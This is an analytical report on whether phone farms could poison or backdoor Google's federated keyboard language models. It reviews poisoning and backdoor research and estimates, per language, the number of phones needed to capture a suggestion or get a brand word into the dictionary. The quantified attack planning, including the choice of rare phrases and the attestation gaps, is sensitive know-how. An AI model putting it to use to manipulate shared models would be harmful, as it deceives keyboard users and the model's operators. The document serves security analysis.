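In the most relevant recent test, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied targeted attacks. They simulated 100 participants with different data, computing power and connections, and made between 1 and 10 per cent of them malicious. The server chose 10 participants at random in each round. The study did not allow attackers to exaggerate their updates, on the grounds that doing so harms the model's ordinary accuracy and gives the attack away.

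Chen and colleagues also rejected the common assumption that an attacker can take part whenever it wants. If the server selects a tenth of participants each round, a given phone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row.

Under these conditions, backdoors that had almost all worked well in idealised tests became unreliable. Some worked on one dataset but failed on another, and adding attackers did not always help. On a dataset of shopping records, one attack succeeded with a certain share of malicious participants, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, which an operator would notice.

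Several attacks still remained strong on photographs and on two text datasets, one of film reviews and one of news articles. The text results are the most relevant to a keyboard, although classifying articles is a simpler task than predicting the next word.

These results confirm Shejwalkar and colleagues' general complaint that laboratory tests exaggerate the danger. But some backdoors survived realistic conditions, which weakens any inference from that study to targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues did not report results for untargeted attacks, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the accuracy figures from 2021. Their smallest share of attackers, 1 per cent, is also ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for data poisoning.

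A farm also cannot use most of the attacks that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *SoK*. They classify four of the six as hybrids, because the attacker both doctors the examples and interferes with the training. The one closest to a farm's method uses rare inputs that honest participants hardly ever have, and it stayed effective on a dataset of hospital records where several others did not. As they describe it, however, this attack also alters the training. For attacks that only poison the data, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites a finding that deliberately mislabelled data can be largely ineffective in federated learning because the averaging dilutes it.

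### Can data do everything that a false update can?

The experiments suggest that supplying data is a much weaker attack than falsifying updates, but Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that the two are equally strong under certain conditions. They presented this as a reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues.

Their theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which every user has a model of their own and a common model ties these together. In the simplest version, training looks for the models that minimise

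L(θ₁, D₁) + … + L(θ_N, D_N) + λ(‖ρ − θ₁‖² + … + ‖ρ − θ_N‖²)

Here θₙ is the personal model of user n, Dₙ is that user's data, ρ is the common model, and L measures how badly the model fits the data. The second part of the formula penalises distance between the common model and the personal ones, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In each round, every user reports a gradient, which tells the server in which direction and how strongly that user's model pulls on the common one. In a gradient attack, the attacker reports whatever pull is most useful. A data poisoner invents a dataset and then calculates everything honestly, as a farm phone would. According to the theorem, if a gradient attack can bring the common model to some target, then a suitable dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker wishes. The converse also holds. The proof needs the following assumptions:

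- A user who supplies enough honest data will end up with a personal model close to the one they want, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property local PAC* learning, after the standard notion of "probably approximately correct" learning.
- The function L is convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley, so training cannot get stuck in the wrong one.
- The penalty takes the form shown above or one of two similar forms, and the server's learning rate is constant.
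- The false gradients converge, so that in the long run the attacker pulls steadily in one direction.

The proof replaces the false gradients with data in two steps. First, the attacker's pull settles to a constant, and a fixed personal model at the right distance from the target would exert the same pull, so the attacker can pretend to have that model instead of falsifying gradients. Second, by the first assumption, any personal model can be learned from enough data, so the attacker makes up examples, labels them as that model would, and lets the unmodified code learn it. To the server, the attacker then looks like a user with unusual opinions whose calculations are all correct.

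A small example shows the idea and its main weakness. Suppose ten honest users each have a personal estimate of 0.60 for "tea", based on so much data that it hardly moves. With the penalty above, the common estimate is the average of all the personal estimates. To lower it to 0.10, an eleventh user needs a personal estimate of −4.9, because (10 × 0.60 − 4.9) / 11 = 0.10.

In the linear models that Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse, a parameter can take any value, and some data would train it to −4.9. But an estimate of how often a word occurs cannot be negative. The eleventh user can lower the common estimate only to about 0.55, by never typing "tea".

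Where parameters have no such limits, poisoning is still difficult because it requires either extreme data or enormous amounts of it. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single example can be enough, but its values must grow with the number of users, and a simple outlier check could catch it. With examples of ordinary size, the number required grows with the square of the number of users, so ten times as many users would require a hundred times as much poisoned data.

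The demonstration used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten honest users with 6,000 images each. One attacker with 2,000 artificial images made the shared model misread every digit as the next one up. The attack needed little data, but the attacker was one of only eleven participants, and the images contained values that no real picture can have. A version with valid images also worked but needed considerably more of them. When the researchers changed the penalty to limit each user's influence to a fixed amount, which resembles clipping, the underlying gradient attack failed.

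How well do the assumptions fit a farm and a keyboard? The one about a steady pull fits very well, since a farm that types the same slogan every day exerts just that. The others fit badly:

- Keyboard models are neural networks, for which L is not convex. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such networks in general. It can apply to the last layer if the rest of the network is fixed, but the attacker must then be able to construct inputs that produce any desired pattern inside the network. With images, a generative model may manage this. A farm has to find words that do it, and the words have to pass as something a person might type.
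- Local PAC* learning requires that a user can always prevail by supplying more data. A cap on the examples per phone prevents this directly, and clipping stops additional data from increasing a phone's pull beyond a fixed size.
- The Gboard systems described so far train one common model for everyone. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that their framework approaches this case as λ becomes very large, but the number of users is then in the millions, where the demand for data is at its worst.

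The theorem refutes the general belief that an attacker is harmless as long as the calculations are done correctly, but it does not show that a farm phone is as powerful as an altered one in a system like Gboard's. There, the limited range of what people can type, together with caps and clipping, restricts a farm phone's influence. If a system had no caps or clipping and accepted unlimited data from each user, requiring unaltered code would offer much less protection.

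Farhadkhani and colleagues also used the theorem to show that no defence can be perfect. If F of N users supply poisoned data, no learning method in their framework can guarantee that the distance between the common model and the honest average will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest users. For a farm with 0.1 per cent of users, that factor is about a thousandth. The influence that no defence can rule out is therefore small, but it grows with the farm's share.

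A farm also needs much less control over the model than the theorem guarantees. If it only wants to change the word the model predicts after one phrase, it can type examples of that phrase directly and does not have to replace the whole model with one of its choosing. Because each phone has so little influence, the farm's success depends mainly on how many phones it has and how many honest users type the same phrase.

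## How many phones would it take to move a model?

The number depends on what the farm wants to change. A few hundred phones may be enough to get a new word noticed for a keyboard's dictionary, because what matters there is how many phones report the word. The farm's influence on a language model depends on its share of everything the model learns from, so the number of phones needed depends on how many people use the language and how often they type the phrase the farm cares about.

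### What a farm could change

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes several features that use Gboard's language models. Next-word prediction suggests a word when the user has finished the previous one. Smart Compose offers a longer continuation while the user is typing. Another feature re-ranks the candidates for a partly typed word.

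An advertiser would probably care most about next-word prediction, where a brand name could appear after a common phrase. Re-ranking matters too, because it could put the brand ahead of more ordinary words after someone types two letters. Smart Compose reuses the next-word model without retraining it, so a change to that model also affects Smart Compose.

All these models choose from a fixed vocabulary, which has 10,000 to 20,000 words for next-word prediction and about 30,000 for re-ranking. If a brand name is missing from the vocabulary, the model cannot suggest it, however often a farm types it. A farm can avoid this problem by promoting an established brand, but it has to get a new name into the vocabulary first.

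Brand names do get into Gboard's dictionary. Google once worked with the Real Academia Española, Spain's language academy, to improve the Spanish version. According to Sun and Sun (2024), in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, many of the missing words were brand names, place names and common personal names.

### How a new word gets into the dictionary

Google also finds new words on users' phones. Since 2025 it has done this with confidential federated analytics, which uses the same kind of TEEs as the new training system but produces statistics instead of a model. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) explain the method in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*.

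Each phone keeps a list of words its user has typed that are missing from its dictionary. It encrypts and uploads the list the same way as training examples. A program inside a TEE limits how many words each phone can contribute and adds up the reports of each word. It then adds random noise to the totals and discards every word whose noisy total falls below a threshold. Google's analysts see only the remaining words and their approximate totals. In one run, the method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

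Van Overveldt and Ramage give the strength of the privacy guarantee, ε = ln 3 per device per week, but not the threshold. Roughly, the guarantee means that one phone's data can make any particular result at most three times as likely. It also implies a minimum for the threshold, because a word that only one person typed must almost never get through.

Suppose each phone can report one word a week and the program uses Laplace noise, a common choice for such totals. The chance that a word with a true total of 1 ends up above a threshold T is then

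½ · e^(−ε(T − 1))

Google allowed a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in an earlier system. With the same value here, T would have to be about 21. If each phone could report seven words a week, the program would need more noise and T would rise to about 156. Google has published neither number, and both depend on these assumptions. Google may also set the threshold much higher than privacy requires, since it is looking for words that many people use.

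If the threshold is near the minimum, a farm of 1,100 phones would pass it easily. More honest users would not make this harder, because the noise depends on how much one phone can contribute, not on how many phones take part. The same farm could therefore get a word through in Indonesian or in a language with a hundredth as many users.

The older method of finding words was probably harder for a farm to influence. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how it built up words one character at a time. If "COV" was a common beginning, the next group of phones could vote for "COVI", and each phone added noise to its vote. The experiments kept only the 10,000 most popular beginnings at each step, so a farm's word would have had to compete with what everybody else was typing.

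For American English, the system divided 15 million users into 30 groups of 500,000, and each user voted in only one group. If all 1,100 farm phones had taken part, each group would have contained about 37 of them. Sun and colleagues calculated that a word with fewer than 45 contributors had at most a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the results. This is the nearest thing to a published threshold, but it does not guarantee that a word with 45 contributors would appear.

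That method needed millions of users and several weeks, and it often missed new words in smaller languages, so Google had good reasons to replace it. But the replacement may have made the dictionary easier for a farm to influence.

Requiring a minimum number of devices would not necessarily help. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) announces plans to let analysts withhold any result that fewer than k devices support, but warns that "fabricated inputs can boost the apparent size of a group". A farm of 1,100 real phones would count as 1,100 devices without fabricating anything.

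After a word passes the threshold, analysts receive it in a list, and Google must build a new vocabulary and train a model with it before the word can reach phones. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that Google did this for an Indonesian re-ranking model. Van Overveldt and Ramage do not mention anyone reviewing the list by hand, although a reviewer might well notice an unknown brand. Even a word that gets into the vocabulary will rarely appear as a suggestion unless the model has learned when to predict it.

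### What share of the training a farm could supply

When Gboard trains a model with differential privacy, every clipped update has equal weight, so the farm's share of all contributions is a reasonable measure of its weight in the model.

In 2026, Daly and colleagues published participation figures for a Japanese model that Google trained in both the old system and the new one. The last three rows of the table are this report's calculations from those figures.

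| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 38 days of training | About 6 days of collecting uploads |
| Rounds and cohort | 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices | 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices |
| Devices that contributed | 8.5 million of 35.5 million available | 17.8 million |
| Who had an advantage | Devices that were available often or at unpopular hours | Nobody, once the upload had arrived |
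| Contributions from 1,100 farm phones | At most about 6,600 of 19.5 million | 1,100 of 17.8 million uploads |
| The farm's share | 0.034% | 0.0062% |
| Phones needed for a share of 0.1% | About 3,250 | About 17,800 |

The estimate for the old system assumes that a phone could contribute once every 144 hours. Daly and colleagues give this as an example of the limits Google used, and it applied to an English model they also describe. At that rate, a phone could contribute about six times in 38 days. With perfect timing it could contribute seven times, which would raise the farm's share to 0.039 per cent.

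Few ordinary phones came close to that, because most were available only at night, when millions of others were too. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 20.5 million never received any work. Another 6.5 million received some but never finished it, for instance because the owner unplugged the phone.

A farm could avoid both problems. Its phones could stay plugged in on Wi-Fi and wait through the hours when few others were available, and nobody would pick them up in the middle of a round. They would be ready again as soon as the 144 hours had passed. The farm's phones made up 0.0031 per cent of the available devices but could have supplied up to 11 times that share of the contributions.

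The new system removes this advantage. It needs 19.5 million contributions for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 each, so it has to use all 17.8 million uploads once and some of them twice. The farm's share is still about twice its share of the available phones, mainly because many ordinary phones had no suitable data to upload, while a farm would make sure that its phones did.

For this model, Google's redesign cut the farm's largest possible share to less than a fifth of what it had been. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought a data poisoner could realistically control a share of at most 0.1 per cent. Reaching that share, or one upload in every thousand, now takes about 17,800 phones. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, data poisoning needed 0.5 or 2.5 per cent of participants, which would mean 89,000 or 445,000 phones here.

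### Smaller languages

Japanese is one of Gboard's larger populations. Google trains a separate model for each combination of language and country, and in 2023 Xu and colleagues estimated how many devices were available for several of them. The table shows the share a farm would have if every device contributed equally.

| Model | Devices | Share of 1,100 phones | Phones needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
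| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 0.13% | 830 |
| English (UK) | 2.38 million | 0.046% | 2,380 |
| German (Germany) | 3.24 million | 0.034% | 3,240 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 0.026% | 4,210 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 9.96 million | 0.011% | 9,960 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 0.0066% | 16,600 |

A farm that would be negligible in Brazil could thus exceed 0.1 per cent in Portugal, although the two countries share a language. The farm's phones would have to belong to the Portuguese population, so a farm abroad could not simply choose the smallest target.

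In the old system, constant availability would have raised the farm's share in Portugal too. Training there took 530 rounds of 6,500 devices each, and no device took part more than eight times. If all 1,100 phones had taken part eight times, they would have supplied 0.26 per cent of the contributions.

These populations are rough estimates from the old system. The new one reached about twice as many Japanese devices, and if it did the same in Portugal, the farm's share would fall by half. But people type on Gboard in more than 900 languages, many of which must have far fewer users than European Portuguese. Xu and colleagues give no estimates for these languages, and it is unclear how many of them have a federated model.

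### What a given share can achieve

Even a farm with a share of only 0.0062 per cent can concentrate all of it on one phrase. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a theory that helps to estimate the effect. They studied gig workers and other users who coordinate their data to influence a platform's algorithm. They did not regard this as an attack, but the same mathematics applies to a phone farm.

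The theory describes the training data as a mixture,

P = αP\* + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ is the distribution of everyone's ordinary data, P\* is the distribution of the group's altered data, and α is the group's share. The group gives all its examples a certain feature, called the signal, and the same label y\*. It succeeds to the extent that the trained model predicts y\* whenever the signal is present. For a keyboard, the signal could be the phrase "a cup of" and y\* a brand of tea.

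In many applications, people can alter an example but not its label. A freelancer can reword a résumé, for instance, but somebody else classifies it. Keyboard users also supply the label, so a farm can use the stronger strategy that Hardt and colleagues analyse, in which the group controls both the example and its label.

Write S(α) for the group's success, meaning the probability that the model predicts y\* for an ordinary example after someone has added the signal to it. Hardt and colleagues prove that

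S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · (((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)) · ξ

The bound depends on three more quantities:

- ξ is the signal's uniqueness, an upper limit on how often the signal occurs in ordinary data. If people type "a cup of" once in every 1,000 examples, ξ is 0.001.
- Δ is the largest gap between the probability of the most popular label and that of y\* in ordinary data with the signal. It is close to 1 if nearly everyone types the same word and nobody types the brand.
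- ε measures how far the model is from the best possible one. At ε = 0, the model always predicts the most common label for each input. Every model meets the definition with ε = 0.5, and at that value the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Take the farm's share in the new Japanese system, α = 0.000062, and assume for now that the model is perfect (ε = 0) and that honest users all type the same word (Δ = 1). For a phrase that occurs once in a million examples,

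S(α) ≥ 1 − 16,128 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.984

For a phrase that occurs once in a thousand,

S(α) ≥ 1 − 16,128 × 0.001 ≈ −15.1

The farm has at least a 98.4 per cent chance of success with the rare phrase. For the common phrase, the lower bound is uninformative because it is zero or less.

The reason is the farm's share of the examples that contain its phrase. Out of a billion examples, the farm supplies 62,000, all containing the phrase. If the phrase is rare, honest users supply only about 1,000 examples of it, so the farm's word follows it 98 per cent of the time. If the phrase is common, they supply about a million, and the figure falls to 6 per cent.

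The next table gives the same bound for other phrases. It also shows how many phones would guarantee 90 per cent success among the 17.8 million uploads, still assuming a perfect model and unanimous honest users.

| How often honest users type the phrase | Guaranteed success of 1,100 phones | Phones needed to guarantee 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000,000 examples | 98.4% | About 180 |
| Once in 100,000 | 84% | About 1,800 |
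| Once in 10,000 | None | About 17,800 |
| Once in 1,000 | None | About 176,000 |

The farm can still succeed when the bound is empty. If its signal is a single phrase, a perfect model will predict the farm's word either always or never, depending on which word is more common after that phrase. The farm succeeds if α is greater than (1 − α)ξΔ. With a phrase that occurs once in a thousand examples, 1,100 phones could put the farm's brand in first place if Δ were below about 0.062, meaning that the brand was already within about 6 percentage points of the leading word. Companies with a close competitor may find this more useful than controlling a phrase that hardly anyone types.

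The same condition limits how much a farm can change in total. To win a phrase, the farm must supply more examples than the honest favourite's lead, and it can use each example only once. Where honest users all agree, the phrases that 1,100 phones could win together account for at most about one in 16,000 predictions, however the farm divides its examples.

That may still be worthwhile for an advertiser. If the users of the 17.8 million phones typed an average of 500 words a day (an invented figure), even a phrase that occurs once in a million words would come up about 8,900 times a day.

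These calculations also assume that every example from the farm contains the phrase and the brand. In practice, typing "a cup of" and then a brand also produces examples for "cup" and "of", which do not help the farm. If only a quarter of its examples help, its effective share falls to 0.0016 per cent. The bound for the rarest phrase is then about 94 per cent, but the farm can win only a quarter as many predictions overall.

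*Sync or Sink* (2025) later extended the bound to several groups acting at once, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extended it to finite samples of data.

### Would a real keyboard model behave this way?

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model to recognise up to ten skills in each résumé. In the résumés it controlled, the group inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words and changed the label to the skill it wanted the model to predict. In more than 2,000 training runs, this worked consistently when the group controlled well under 0.5 per cent of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

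When the group could change only the text, it needed about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the desired label. Even then, it could get that skill onto the model's list but not reliably into first place. A farm also controls the label, and it may not need first place if the keyboard shows several suggestions.

The experiment supports the general claim that small groups can have large effects, but it also reveals a gap in the theory. The dash appeared nowhere else in the résumés, so ξ was zero, and the theorem would guarantee complete success for a group of any size, even a single résumé, as long as ε was below 0.5. In the experiment, success instead rose gradually with the size of the group and was lower with fewer passes through the data, because a real model has to be trained on a pattern enough times to learn it.

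The theorem allows for this through ε, but the allowance is hard to use. For the rare phrase in the example, the bound is still 92 per cent at ε = 0.4 and reaches zero only at about 0.49. However, 98 per cent of the data for that phrase favour the farm's choice, so a model that ignored the farm and kept suggesting the honest favourite would have an ε close to 0.5 for that phrase. Assuming a smaller ε is therefore almost the same as assuming that the model has learned what the farm wanted to teach it.

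This is doubtful for Gboard, because its models are small. The ones that Xu and colleagues describe have between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters, and Google had trained models of up to 10 million in the new system by September 2026. A model of this size cannot store a separate answer for every phrase and has to treat similar phrases alike, so honest users who type "a mug of" or "a pot of" also affect what it predicts after "a cup of". If a phrase that occurs once in a million examples shares its prediction with 100 others like it, the farm is competing with honest users over a prediction that comes up about once in 10,000 examples, where the bound sets no useful limit.

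The farm's examples are also rarely used in training. In the new Japanese run, an average round included 0.4 farm phones among 6,500, and each farm phone contributed only once or twice during training, whereas the résumé model went through all its data five times. Gboard's models are also first trained on public web text, so they already have predictions for many phrases before any phone takes part. Google also adds noise for privacy, which increased the share a group needed in the image experiments of *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025).

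A large enough model might memorise the farm's phrase from a small number of examples. Hardt and colleagues cite Manoj and Blum (2021), who showed that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor in a two-label classifier, provided the model can memorise enough. If Google moves to much larger keyboard models, which is one of the aims of the new system, that assumption about memorisation will become more realistic and rare phrases will be easier to capture.

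Hardt and colleagues also study models that learn in small steps, as Gboard's do. If a group can see the model and change its data at every step, it can steer even a complicated model to a chosen target under certain conditions. Hardt and colleagues call this kind of interaction typical of federated learning. But a farm cannot use this strategy, because it cannot read the model in training and, in the new system, has to upload its examples before training starts.

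Without such adjustments, their result covers only convex problems, which are simpler than training a keyboard model. In a convex problem, a group can hold the model at a target if its data pull the parameters hard enough to balance everyone else's data. Because the farm's share is 0.0062 per cent, its average example would have to pull about 16,000 times as hard as the average honest one. This is possible only if the honest examples barely pull against the target, either because they cancel each other out or because few of them concern the same phrase. A farm could therefore make a narrow change that honest typing barely opposes, but it could not redirect the model as a whole.

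No published experiment appears to have measured how many phones it takes to change one suggestion in a production keyboard. For a rare Japanese phrase, the theorem gives an optimistic figure of about 180 phones, while the Reddit experiment suggests tens or hundreds of thousands. In European Portuguese, the same Reddit figures would correspond to only about 4,000 or 21,000 phones.

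## Do such farms exist, and has one steered a learning system?

Phone farms with more than a thousand phones exist. People have also used real phones and ordinary accounts to mislead systems that learn from their users or count them. But none of the cases below involved federated learning, and farms have easier ways to make money than steering a federated model.

### Doublespeed

Doublespeed is a Silicon Valley start-up that uses a phone farm to run social media accounts with AI-generated personalities, which promote its clients' products. Its chief executive openly announced it in October 2025 as a bot farm backed by venture capital, according to the Taiwanese news report *矽谷新創擁抱虛無主義 AI農場成社群行銷新常態* (商傳媒, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz invested $1 million, and clients pay between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, according to *AI "Phone Farm" Startup Gets Funding from Marc Andreessen*.

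In December 2025, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that a hacker had taken control of more than 1,000 of the company's phones. The hacker put the number at "around 1100" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Doublespeed Hack Reveals What Its AI-Generated Accounts Are Promoting*. The previous section's estimates for a farm of 1,100 phones rely on this one anonymous person's count.

The hacker could see which TikTok account each phone used, what tasks were waiting and which proxies (relay servers that hide a phone's real internet address) the company used. He also took a picture with one phone's camera. IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans* reported that the picture appeared to show the phone on a rack with others. This suggests that Doublespeed uses complete handsets.

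His list contained more than 400 TikTok accounts. About 200 were advertising products such as supplements and a massage roller, mostly without disclosing that the posts were ads. The others may have been "warming up", the company's term for making an account look genuine so that TikTok does not ban it. Social networks try to remove such accounts, which is why Doublespeed pays for real phones.

Doublespeed later suffered at least one more breach. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* describes how a hacker got into a back-end system and tried to make the company's accounts post memes calling Andreessen Horowitz the "antichrist". Penligent, a security company, dates that report to April 2026. By July, Doublespeed claimed that about 6,000 businesses were waiting for its service, though 商傳媒 noted that its accounts still needed human help.

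### Farm kits and what they cost

Smaller operators can buy a ready-made farm as a kit. The most detailed study of these kits is *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy* (July 2026), in which Elizen, Santos and Sell of HUMAN Security describe one they bought and took apart. HUMAN Security sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in presenting farms as a growing threat. The researchers use "FunFoneFarm" to refer to the whole market, not one operation.

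The kit was a chassis that held 20 phones and supplied them with power, a network connection and a link to a controlling computer. The phones were circuit boards without screens or cases. Sellers often salvage such boards from broken phones or buy factory rejects, and they list the kits on ordinary shopping sites. A chassis with 20 boards costs about $1,000.

HUMAN puts the cost of a scam phone farm at $2,790 a month with no upfront payment, but the items in its cost table add up to $2,970, so someone probably swapped two digits. The figure covers 25 virtual phones, rented for a total of $1,200 a month, and everything else a romance scammer needs, including internet addresses, AI services and people to chat with victims. It does not include any handsets or boards. Only $1,220 goes on the phones and the software that controls them. In the cheaper version, the operator buys a chassis and spends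 another $4,000 on equipment for generating content, then pays $450 a month.

Farms used to need many workers. According to Elizen and colleagues, operators now commonly use Auto.js, a program that reads a phone's screen and simulates taps, swipes and typing. Writing scripts for it took some skill, but an operator can now describe the task in plain language and let an AI assistant write the script. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia had forced trafficked people to talk with victims, and chatbots have taken over much of that work.

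The cheapest operations still need some people. Both of HUMAN's budgets include money for chatters, and the AI in the kit helps the operator write scripts but does not run the farm. Santos (2026), in *When Fraud Becomes a Subscription*, thinks these operations may eventually need very few people.

A farm operator who wanted to steer a keyboard's model would benefit from the same savings, because a language model can cheaply write the large amounts of varied, plausible text needed to carry the chosen phrase. But farms built for social media mostly scroll, tap and post. Text that a script inserts directly into an app may never pass through the keyboard, so the operator would have to adapt the software or pay people to type.

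Operators can also rent real phones. Glasshand's *Real iPhones & Macs for AI Agents* advertises monthly rental of iPhones in the company's data centre for customers' AI agents to use. An agent sees the screen through a dedicated controller and taps and types as a person would. Glasshand suggests uses such as managing social media accounts and testing apps, and most customers may well rent for honest reasons. Still, the service supplies both the genuine phone and a substitute for the worker. HUMAN Security (2026) reports that several cloud providers rent out physical phones as well as virtual ones.

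### Which of these phones would pass attestation?

News reports and security companies use "phone farm" for three kinds of equipment, and attestation treats them differently.

| | What it is | Price | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete handset | An ordinary phone | About $25 for the cheapest, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | Yes, if the software is unmodified and recent enough |
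| Phone board | The main circuit board of a phone, without screen or case | About $50, including a share of the chassis | Possibly |
| Cloud phone | An Android system in a data centre that customers operate remotely | $10 to $30 a month from one large provider | Probably not, unless there is an unmodified phone behind it |

It is least clear whether the boards would pass attestation. A phone's attestation keys are in security hardware on the board, and neither Google's nor Apple's attestation covers the screen or the case, so a salvaged board with its original software might pass. However, the phones that HUMAN examined were often several generations old, and a server that required recent security updates would reject many of them. Sellers may also have modified the software to make the boards easier to control. Elizen and colleagues do not report testing their kit against attestation.

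Phone farms commonly use boards. In March 2024, China's state broadcaster showed chassis with 20 boards each, according to Vumetric's *Exposed* (2024). Each phone was signed in to a different account, and the operators often changed the phones' IP addresses.

Cloud phones vary more. Group-IB, another company that sells fraud detection, describes some that run on server chips and others on boxes of real phone boards. Some providers let customers change the phone's apparent model or gain full control of its system. Such a phone should fail Google's stricter checks. Group-IB still reports that cloud phones often present "valid app integrity signals", but it does not specify which ones, so they may come from weaker checks than hardware-backed attestation.

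Complete handsets do pass such checks, according to Adex, a company that works against advertising fraud.

If boards do pass, hardware is affordable even for a large farm. At HUMAN's price, 1,100 boards would cost $55,000. The 830 phones needed for a share of 0.1 per cent in European Portuguese would cost about $42,000, and the 17,800 needed in Japanese about $890,000. (HUMAN does not give these totals, which follow from its price for one chassis and leave out electricity, connections and staff.)

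### Cases in which users moved a system

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart of 99 smartphones through Berlin. Google Maps showed a traffic jam where he walked. *Google Maps Hacks* (Weckert, 2020) describes turning a green street red on the map, which leads the app to send drivers another way.

Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that he could not afford to buy the phones, so he spent more than a year arranging to borrow some from friends and rent the rest for a single day. Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card and was running navigation. Others later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones. Google replied that it enjoyed creative uses of Maps.

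These phones were genuine and accurately reported their location and speed. The error was to assume that a slow phone on a road means a slow car. The trick reportedly worked only when the street was otherwise empty, for the same reason that a farm could capture a rare phrase more easily than a common one. But Maps was estimating current traffic, which did not require training a model on Weckert's phones, and the jam disappeared when he left.

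Waze, a navigation app that Google also owns, relies partly on reports from drivers. In 2016 the Daily Herald reported on a man named Connor in Takoma Park, near Washington, whose street had filled with drivers avoiding roadworks. Every rush hour for two weeks, he reported accidents, speed traps or other obstructions that did not exist, until Waze removed him. He was an ordinary user sending false reports, and Waze could stop him because the reports could be traced to his account.

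Two students at the Technion, an Israeli university, had attacked Waze on a much larger scale in 2014. They used a program that impersonated smartphones to register thousands of fake users, as Popular Science's *Israeli Students Spoof Waze App With Fake Traffic Jam* describes. These users sent false locations and reported being stuck in traffic. The fake jam lasted for hours and led drivers to change their routes, according to Gravé-Lazi's *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams*. Attestation is designed to stop this kind of attack, because the fake users had no real phones.

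Gmail's spam filter, unlike the traffic maps, is a model that Google trains on what users do. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) surveyed attacks on such classifiers, drawing on his experience fighting abuse at Google. The attack he and his colleagues saw most often was model skewing, in which the attacker pollutes the training data to move the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects. A spammer can attempt this by marking spam as legitimate mail, and Gmail's filter was among the targets.

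The Gmail case is the closest to the threat against a keyboard. The labels came from users' behaviour, a model learned from them, and the attackers expected to profit. It is good evidence that people will try to steer a model through its ordinary inputs, but not that they succeed. Google could also see which accounts had submitted which labels, an advantage it lacks in federated learning.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of users corrupting an AI system, but it is unclear how much it learned from them. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist and otherwise offensive messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

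Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. The attack steered a learning system only if Tay learned the phrases as well as repeating them. In that case, a small group changed a model's behaviour in less than a day, but each user apparently had far more influence over Tay than federated averaging would give them.

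| Case | Genuine devices? | Did a model learn from the input? | Federated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, 2020 | Yes, 99 phones | Probably not | No |
| Waze, one resident, 2016 | Apparently, one user | Probably not | No |
| Waze, Technion students, 2014 | No, thousands of simulated phones | Probably not | No |
| Gmail, described in 2018 | Unknown, and Gmail does not require a phone | Yes | No |
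| Tay, 2016 | Unknown, but the users were real people | Possibly | No |

### Would anyone notice an attack on a federated model?

None of these systems used federated training, so they do not show whether anyone has steered a federated model. A lack of public reports would not prove that nobody has, because such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

All of these incidents became public because somebody could see what had happened. Weckert filmed his, Waze and Gmail could trace the input to accounts, and anyone could read Tay's tweets. But the engineers of a federated keyboard cannot inspect what individual phones contribute, and their tests before release may not cover the phrase a farm targets. A user who sees a brand name suggested after "a cup of" has no reason to suspect a farm, since the brand could simply be popular.

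If such attacks rarely become public, hearing of none is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that we start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has steered a federated model. If such an attack had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower our estimate to about 2 per cent. If it had only a 5 per cent chance, our estimate should fall only to about 9.5 per cent.

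An attack could still come to light in other ways, for example if an employee talked or a hacker broke into the farm. Doublespeed, a large farm, was hacked twice. Outsiders learned what it was doing without TikTok's help, and TikTok labelled the accounts only after someone had told it about them. The hacker could see the farm's pending tasks, and the reporting on the first breach describes activity only on TikTok, with plans to expand to Instagram, Reddit and X. This is some evidence that Doublespeed was not trying to steer a keyboard, but little evidence about other farms.

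HUMAN's researchers found people using farms for romance scams, investment fraud, fake job offers, fake social media accounts and adult content marketing. Because the researchers were investigating fraud, they would have had no particular reason to notice a farm that typed the same phrase into a keyboard.
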